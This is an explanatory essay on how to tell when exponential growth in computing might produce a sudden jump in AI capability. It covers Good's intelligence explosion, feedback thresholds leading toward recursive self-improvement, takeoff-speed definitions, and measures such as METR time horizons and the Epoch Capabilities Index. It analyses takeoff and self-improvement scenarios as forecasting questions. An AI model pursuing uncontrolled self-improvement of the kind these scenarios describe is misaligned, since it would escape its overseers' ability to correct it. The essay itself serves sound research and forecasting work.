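# How to identify the point at which exponential growth in computing would produce a sudden jump in AI capability

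## Why an exponential trend has no turning point of its own

Exponential growth is growth with a constant doubling time. The computing power used for artificial intelligence has grown this way for decades. In many forecasts, this growth will at some point "take over" and cause a jump in AI capability, meaning that many years' worth of progress at the earlier rate will arrive at once. Writers on the subject call this a takeoff, or the singularity.

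A quantity that always doubles in the same time grows by the same factor every year, so the trend alone gives no reason to expect a jump in one year rather than another. A forecast of when the jump will happen must therefore rely on some other factor, which proponents have found hard to identify.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year and that spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold. The largest training runs (the computations that produce a new model) use about four times as much computing power each year. Algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, meaning that a given level of AI performance requires about a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Multiplying the gains in hardware, spending and algorithms gives roughly tenfold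 annual growth in what the field calls effective compute. Each factor is considerably uncertain, but all three have been fairly steady for a decade or more.

### The knee that moves

An exponential trend follows A(t) = A0 × 2^(t/T), where A0 is the amount at date zero and T is the doubling time. T is six months if the amount grows fourfold a year and about 20 months if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

If we start the clock s years later, the formula becomes A(t + s) = 2^(s/T) × A(t), which is the old curve multiplied by a constant. Moving along an exponential is therefore the same as changing the units on the vertical axis. Without numbers on the axes, a reader could not tell an early stretch of the curve from a late one.

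The apparent bend in an exponential curve, popularly called the "knee", depends on where the chart ends. On ordinary axes the curve looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The latest doubling therefore always supplies half the curve's height, and the latest two supply three quarters. On a square chart that covers ten doublings, the line becomes steeper than 45 degrees about 2.8 doublings before the right-hand edge. If the computing used in training runs doubles every six months, a five-year chart ending in January 2021 has its knee in about August 2019, and one ending in January 2027 has it in about August 2025, even if nothing unusual happened in either month. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

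The writer Kevin Kelly made this point against the singularity twenty years ago, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Had Benjamin Franklin drawn the same sort of chart in 1800, Kelly argued, it would have put the singularity in 1800. Kelly also reproduced a set of plots by Philip Winston: extend the time axis by ten years and the part that looked vertical lies down flat, while a new vertical part appears at the new edge. (Kelly speaks of an infinite slope, which overstates it. An exponential gets steep but is never vertical.)

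Kelly was criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a singularity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he maintained that the curve becomes transformative once it has climbed high enough. That claim is about the curve's level, so Kelly's argument does not refute it.

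### Shapes that do have special dates

Other kinds of growth behave differently, and people arguing about AI often switch between kinds without saying so. In the table, each kind starts at 1.

| Shape | Rule | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | multiply by 2 each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
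| Superexponential | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 / (6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no finite value |
| S-shaped | 16 / (1 + 15 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 13.0 |

Superexponential growth has a percentage growth rate that keeps rising, so it eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, and would reach infinity at a finite date if its formula held throughout. The hyperbola in the table doubles after three years, then after a year and a half, then after nine months. It is easy to miss because in year 5 it only equals the straight line and is still far below the exponential. It passes the exponential only about five weeks before the date at which it would reach infinity.

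A hyperbola does have a special date, when it reaches infinity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes a well-known argument in which computing speed doubles every two years of a designer's working time, and the designers are themselves AIs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers notes that physics would stop the process well short of infinity. With human designers, the same rule gives a plain exponential, so the special date appears only when the output of the process begins to set its speed.

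An S-shaped curve also has a special point, halfway to its ceiling, where growth begins to slow. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every natural process that looks exponential is in fact following an S-curve, and suggests treating Kurzweil's knee as the point where the S-curve starts to fall below the exponential. That would leave only about tenfold growth to come. The arithmetic is right, because a standard S-curve is 10 percent below the matching exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. But before that point the two curves are nearly indistinguishable, so nobody can work out where the ceiling is from a trend that still looks exponential. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves and describes the long trend in computing as a cascade of them, with a new technology taking over as the old one runs out. This fits the record so far but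 doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive in time.

### Where the idea of a takeover came from

The exponential part of the idea comes from the chip industry. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point was the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reported that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to continue doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. The industry managed nine doublings in the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about two. In 1975 Moore lowered the expected rate to one doubling every two years, partly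 because newer data included more microprocessors, which packed components less densely than memory chips. Moore's law, as people came to call it, therefore had an early break point, which is a point where a trend stops following its earlier rule, in this case through a lasting change of rate. The change came from what manufacturers were building and could not have been predicted from the trend line alone. Moore's article predicted home computers and automatic controls for cars, but not a takeover by machines.

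The explosive half comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already held that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version everyone cites is Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. An ultraintelligent machine, in Good's definition, far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. The argument then takes two steps:

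1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
2. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Neither step of the argument depends on Moore's law or any other trend in computing, which is one reason the argument has lasted longer than many hardware forecasts.

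The argument also assumes, without saying so, that each better machine comes at least as easily as the last. This seemed natural to Good (1962), who supposed that going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the cost many times, but that a "baby Newton" would then need only a small percentage more. Chalmers calls the assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument. It could fail through diminishing returns. With Chalmers's figures, a 10 percent gain in intelligence would allow only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

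If every generation instead brings the same 10 percent improvement and takes the same time, the result is an ordinary exponential, which doubles about every seven generations and, like Moore's law, has no turning point. If each generation also takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, the curve is a hyperbola. Good's two steps are compatible with all of these outcomes, and which one occurs depends on quantities he did not estimate.

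Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the hardware trend with Good's feedback argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely" on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the explosion that would follow on Good's argument that progress speeds up once such intelligence drives it. Kurzweil's method is similar. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he describes a graph of calculations per second per dollar that has been a straight line on a logarithmic scale since 1939. He picked the level that human-like ability seemed to need, read off 2029 as the date the trend would reach it, and still expects the singularity itself in 2045.

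### Level thresholds and feedback thresholds

A break in an exponential trend, or in its effects, has to come from either a level threshold or a feedback threshold. A level threshold is a level of computing power or ability beyond which the consequences change. A feedback threshold is the point at which AI's contribution to AI research outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress.

Kurzweil's reply to Kelly depends on growth reaching a certain level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled each year from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million at the same pace, and the world changed. That is a fair point, but Kurzweil doesn't say how many machines it took to bring about the change. Perhaps there was no such number, and the effects built up over several doublings. A level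 can produce a jump only if its consequences appear within a short stretch of the curve, as a video call goes from useless to usable over a fairly narrow range of connection speeds.

Given a level L, the date of crossing is t = T × log2(L/A0). Because the date depends on the logarithm of L, even a large error in L shifts it by only a few doublings, but that can still mean years. If the guess at L is a thousand times too low, the crossing comes about ten doublings late, which is five years for a quantity that doubles every six months and about seventeen for one that grows 1.5-fold a year. Kurzweil's estimate of the computing needed to match a human being was 10,000 trillion calculations per second in 2006 and about a trillion in the 2024 interview.

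A feedback threshold changes the curve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a clear physical example. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, layer by layer. The pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is below 1 and multiplies if k is above 1. Each added layer raised k a little, and Fermi had calculated that it would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. Layer 57 was made of the same material as layer 56, so a chart of the number of bricks would not have shown the threshold.

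The pile also shows that crossing the threshold does not determine how fast the growth is. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. Had k been 1.0006 for the promptly released neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The shorter generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, would have turned the experiment into a disaster. Yudkowsky explicitly offers the pile as an illustration, not as evidence that AI will behave like uranium. The comparison breaks down because Fermi could predict which layer would cross the threshold from his understanding of neutrons and uranium atoms, whereas nobody, Yudkowsky wrote, had a comparable grasp of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine.

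The two thresholds would produce different evidence, so a forecaster who doesn't specify which one to expect leaves it unclear what to look for. After a level threshold, computing power can keep doubling at the same pace while its effects change. After a feedback threshold, AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stay the same.

Some forecasts instead expect the break when a bottleneck disappears, meaning an input that limits progress however abundant the others become. Removing a bottleneck can produce either kind of transition. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software. If so, hardware could accumulate unused until someone found the right algorithm, and capability would then rise a great deal in one step, as at a level threshold. Vinge described a case in which hardware progress stalls because people cannot automate the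 increasingly complex work of designing chips. AI that could design chips would remove that bottleneck and also create a feedback loop, since better chips would run better AI designers.

AI leaders are similarly vague. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes them as expecting ever-larger models to keep improving until they cross a "mysterious 'takeoff' line" into self-improvement. Locating that line requires a scale for capability as well as a growth rate, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, the same exponential growth in effective compute could yield linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Anyone who forecasts a takeover therefore needs to specify which transition they mean, how they would measure it, and what value would mark it before the date is worth discussing.

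## Choosing the measure and saying what counts as a jump

Whether AI progress looks smooth or sudden depends partly on which measure is plotted. Suppose an AI agent must complete a 50-step task, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^50. The table shows one agent as it improves.

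| Success per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success on the 50-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 50 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 10 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 1 | 95% | 693 steps |

Success per step rises by less than ten percentage points, while success on the whole task goes from almost never to almost always. More than half of that rise comes as success per step goes from 0.95 to 0.99. The length in the last column grows about a hundredfold. If mistakes become rarer at a steady rate, this growth is exponential, because halving the mistakes roughly doubles the length. A customer who pays only for finished 50-step jobs would see a sudden jump, though an engineer who had been counting mistakes would have expected it.

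### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about what counts as a jump since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In multi-digit arithmetic, a typical case, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply.

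Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of these leaps. An arithmetic answer earned credit only if every digit was right, much like the 50-step task. When they scored the same kind of answers by how many symbols needed correcting, the improvement was gradual. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

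Jason Wei, who was first author on the 2022 paper, answered that an almost correct sum is still wrong, so a score that gives no partial credit is often the one that matters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the mirage account. It plots test scores against each model's error in predicting text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain value, even under scores that gave partial credit.

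The size at which a jump appears also depends partly on chance. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points. The runs fell into two clusters, one that learned the skill and one that did not, and the share of successful runs changed gradually with size. A company that trains only one large model of each size would see a jump instead of this gradual change.

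So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported leaps, but not all of them. As of 2026, there is no agreed scale that would settle the rest. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed ten ways to measure an agent's ability and mostly declined to say which is best. A jump that disappears under a closely related score is poor evidence that the driver of progress has changed. It can still mark a change in consequences if those depend on finishing the whole task, and a level threshold requires only a change in consequences.

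### What the candidate measures record

| Measure | What it records | Weakness when looking for a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | Calculations per dollar | Stays smooth even if software leaps |
| Training compute | Calculations used to produce a model | Follows budgets, so one large purchase looks like a jump |
| Benchmark accuracy | Share of a fixed set of questions answered correctly | Cannot pass 100%, so a successful series always flattens |
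| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability | Depends on the tasks and on the probability chosen |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | One score combined from many benchmarks | Has no natural unit and dilutes a leap in a single skill |
| Economic output | Value of the goods and services produced | Responds late, because firms take time to adopt new tools |

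The two computing measures track inputs. They suit a forecast like Kurzweil's, which is based on a required amount of computing, but they cannot be used to tell whether capability has jumped.

Benchmark accuracy can be converted to a scale with no upper limit. One such scale, mentioned in METR's review, is the number of "nines of reliability", −log10(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It goes from 1 to 2 to 3 as success rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent. This scale requires a test with almost no errors, because a perfect model would score 98 percent if 2 percent of the questions had wrong answer keys. METR (2026) estimates that measuring even a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length.

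### How the time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because nobody could say what a benchmark score meant outside the benchmark. The method has three stages:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity against the clock. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no usable times, it estimates the length.
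2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) to the results. Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, it is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has roughly these values. For the imaginary agent with a constant chance of a mistake at each step, the 50 percent horizon would be only about three times the 80 percent one. Real agents' failures depend more on the particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed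 results on the rest.

A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do any 12-hour job, or that it works alone for 12 hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's measured horizon can fall even when its performance improves. METR (2026) altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, and its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it dropped to 50 percent at a longer task length.

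The same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model whose horizon moved through the 2-to-30-minute range would therefore appear to jump after a modest improvement.

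The choice of tasks matters about as much. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 advanced through the one-to-four-hour range, where the suite had only 14 tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and the estimate for an early GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though no model had changed. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

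Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This robustness helps in comparing growth rates but not in judging whether a model has passed a particular number of hours.

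The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents reach longer horizons when testers let them process more tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that some of the trend therefore comes from using more computing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replies that models cost more per task because the tasks are longer, and that at the 50 percent horizon they still cost only about 3 percent as much as a person. If that figure is right, higher spending did not create the trend, but comparisons between models still need to state the budget.

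Critics such as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, object that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the difference, using tasks from the company's own researchers. Agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Drawing METR's curve through the geometric midpoints of those two bands gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This horizon is far below the benchmark figures, but it doubles about every five months.

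The same curves put the 80 percent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a rate at which it would double in about a year and a half. These numbers are rough, since each is drawn from two points and extrapolated beyond the measured bands. They fit Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work has grown much more slowly than expected from METR's chart. They also show that one set of results can support both a fast trend and a slow one.

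A similar disagreement followed the release of Opus 4.6. At 50 percent success it seemed to leap ahead of earlier models, but a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that at 80 percent it lay close to the straight line through them. Neither percentage is better in general, because a 50 percent success rate may be useful for software that someone will check before use but not for a ship's autopilot. The forecaster has to choose the percentage before seeing the result, based on the consequence in question.

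### When AI outruns the longest tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails. If it passes every task, a larger h always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite whether the model could handle slightly harder tasks or vastly harder ones.

Estimates become unreliable well before that point. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been due to chance. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Near the suite's ceiling, estimates become both larger and less certain, which can look on a chart just like the jump forecasters have in mind.

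AISI had the same problem in cybersecurity. In its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI could calculate a horizon only by capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy. In November 2026 METR released a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. New tasks can change the measure as well as its ceiling, as the earlier enlargement did. A break that coincides with a new suite therefore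 needs checking on the tasks both versions share.

A surprising result can still be informative when a model is near a test's ceiling. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do without writing out its reasoning. The estimate ranged from 8 minutes to an hour because the model had solved nearly all the tasks in the suite. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, so even the low end of the range exceeded the forecast.

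The time horizon can also become infinite by definition. In its January 2026 list of the measure's limitations, METR accepts that there is a good argument for giving an AI with fully general abilities an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. To get there, the horizon would have to grow superexponentially, even if the underlying skills improved at a constant pace. One variant compares how quickly AI and human success rates fall as tasks lengthen. As the two slopes become equal, the task length at which the lines cross grows without limit, which is how one post came to be titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, or about 845,000 years. Measures based on human effort stop working once AI does better at every budget, but METR notes in its review that the ratio of human to AI cost for the same result stays finite.

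### How the ECI works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, reduces dependence on any one suite by combining dozens of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. An old and a new model with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a model released between them that shares benchmarks with each.

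This is METR's formula with C in place of the logarithm of h. A steady gain in ECI points therefore corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate, so a straight line on the ECI does not mean that progress is slow.

Only differences between scores on the index are meaningful. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every C and D changes no predicted score. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every α by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The equal spacing of the points depends on the assumed S-shaped formula. A different S-curve would rank the models in much the same order but could make a straight trend curved, so a slight acceleration could result from the choice of formula.

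Averaging hides some jumps, because a model that improves enormously at one skill and little at others gains only modestly on the ECI. Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview looked like a leap on METR's chart but was close to trend across a wider range of abilities. That is a fair argument about general intelligence, but it would offer little reassurance to a bank worried about hacking. The index also has a ceiling problem, since strong models' scores come to depend on the few benchmarks they have not yet mastered. Anthropic calculates an internal version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released.

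### Measuring a jump in years

Once the measure is fixed, a jump needs a size. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses it as the number of years of earlier progress that would have brought the same improvement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

Take a trend that has doubled every year, and a new entry 16 times better than the last. Sixteen is 2 to the fourth power, so the entry is worth four years of progress. If the previous record is a year old, the trend had already predicted one doubling, and the jump is three years. In general:

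jump in years = log(improvement) / log(yearly growth factor) − years since the last record

AI Impacts finds a jump in computer chess in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress. It excludes cases in which a measure first rises above zero, because the first scooter of any brand would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters.

Katja Grace reported the results of the group's historical survey in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The survey covered 37 technological trends and found ten events that had clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on some measure. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Three of the ten show what goes into such a finding:

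- Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. In energy per dollar, they brought no clear progress at first.
- In 1987 physicists found that a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen superconducts at a far higher temperature than any earlier material. The record advanced by about 140 years.
- The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if the size of earlier warships had been growing exponentially. If their growth was hyperbolic, which also fits the record, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

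About a third of the trends contained one of these century-sized jumps, but the team chose many trends because it suspected they contained one, so that share overstates how common the jumps are. The rate was roughly one in a thousand per trend per year.

Using this as a base rate for AI is a problem because a jump's size in years depends on how fast the field was already improving. A 16-fold improvement equals about 279 years of progress in a field that improves by 1 percent a year, but four years in one that doubles annually. A century's jump in the faster field would require a 2^100-fold improvement. The survey's large jumps come mostly from slow trends, so we can infer little from their rarity about fast ones. A jump far too small for the survey's top category could still be the one that forecasters fear. If time horizons double every four months, a jump of only two years is a 64-fold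 increase, enough to turn one working day into three months of work.

Another objection is that AI is a new kind of technology and might start at a high level on measures that nobody has tracked. AI Impacts replies that an important new trait would also show up in something people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It also argues that although software spreads quickly to many machines, it usually replaces a slightly worse program already running on them. Both arguments assume that a slightly worse predecessor is in use, which could be false if a company had much stronger unreleased models.

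The survey also does not cover feedback well. AI Impacts concedes that in an intelligence explosion each step might be only a little faster than the last, so no single step would count as a discontinuity. It responds that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate. The survey is a good reason to doubt a jump for which nobody offers a mechanism, but if someone does offer one, the mechanism itself has to be assessed.

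### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year.

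A takeoff that this test calls slow can still be very quick. Suppose output follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity on some date. It doubles between eight years and four years before that date, then doubles again in two years, then in one. The test classes this as a slow takeoff, even though growth that was already unprecedented becomes far faster in under a decade. If instead output grew by 10 percent a year and then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would be fast. The test is therefore about whether people would have warning, in the form of a world already transformed before the most extreme change arrived.

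The main advantage of measuring a jump by how fast economic output doubles is that it requires no scale for intelligence. But the result wouldn't be known until output had doubled in a year, so the measure is better for judging a jump afterwards than for warning of one. It could also class a sudden gain in capability as slow if factories, laws or cautious customers held back its use.

### Steps, changes of slope and curvature

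Progress can rise above an exponential trend in three ways, which call for different explanations. On a logarithmic chart, where an exponential trend is a straight line, a step moves the line up without changing its slope. A lasting increase in slope gives growth a shorter but still constant doubling time. With upward curvature, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so growth is superexponential. The table shows how far each would put AI ahead of its old trend, in years of progress at the old rate.

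| Years since the break | Step worth three years | Growth rate doubles and stays there | Growth rate keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The lead in year three is the same in every column, so looking at that year alone can't distinguish the three kinds of change. A new algorithm that everyone adopts at once could cause a step. A new training method that keeps producing gains, or AI assistance that speeds up research by a fixed amount, could change the slope. A self-reinforcing loop should produce curvature.

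Gaps between releases make the shapes harder to distinguish. If ability doubles every four months and a company releases a model every six months, each model is 2.8 times better than the last, and smooth progress looks like a series of steps. The jump formula therefore subtracts the time since the last record.

One or two models above the trend line also aren't enough to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat AISI's earlier trend, AISI wrote that it could not tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster rate. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a one-off step at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models point to a lasting change of slope. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that change as a line about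 twice as steep since October 2025.

Curvature is the hardest of the three to measure and matters most to a forecast. METR's January list gives an example from the AI Futures Project's timelines model, which has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Little data is available to estimate this parameter, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

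## Testing whether brain-level computing power is a break point

The oldest proposed level threshold is the point at which a machine can do as many calculations per second as a human brain. Several forecasters estimated that number, and computers have since passed most of their estimates, so we can check whether AI capability jumped at those points.

### Three estimates of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The calculation in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) has three steps:

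1. The retina picks out edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 trillion.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic millimeter as the retina. Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons instead and got a figure ten times lower, according to his web page *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

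Kurzweil added estimates based on two more brain regions. Software that locates sounds as well as people do needs about 10^11 calculations a second, and the areas that do this hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which gives 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum suggested 10^15. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil settled on 10^16 to be conservative.

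The most careful estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith uses several methods, including scaling up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did, but gives more weight to estimating how much arithmetic would reproduce the signals between neurons. That method suggests 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

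Energy use also limits the brain to erasing at most about 7 × 10^21 bits of information a second, because it runs on about 20 watts and erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that matching it would take more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. Both judgments assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

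### From estimates to dates

The H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022 and now a standard unit of AI hardware, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. The table shows when different kinds of hardware reach each estimate. Its last column starts from the price Carlsmith gave in 2020, about $10,000 for a chip capable of 10^14 operations a second, and assumes that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year as it did the year before.

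| Operations per second | Whose figure | First large system | Equivalent in H100s | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec | Supercomputer, 2005 | A tenth of one | 2026 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's middle estimate | Supercomputer, 2008 | 1 | 2031 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | Supercomputer, 2011 | 10 | 2037 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | Supercomputer, 2018 | 100 | 2043 |
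| 10^21 | Enough, with over 90 percent probability, in Carlsmith's view | OpenAI's whole fleet, 2025 | 1 million | 2065 |

(Supercomputer rankings use more precise arithmetic than AI chips do, so the comparison is rough.)

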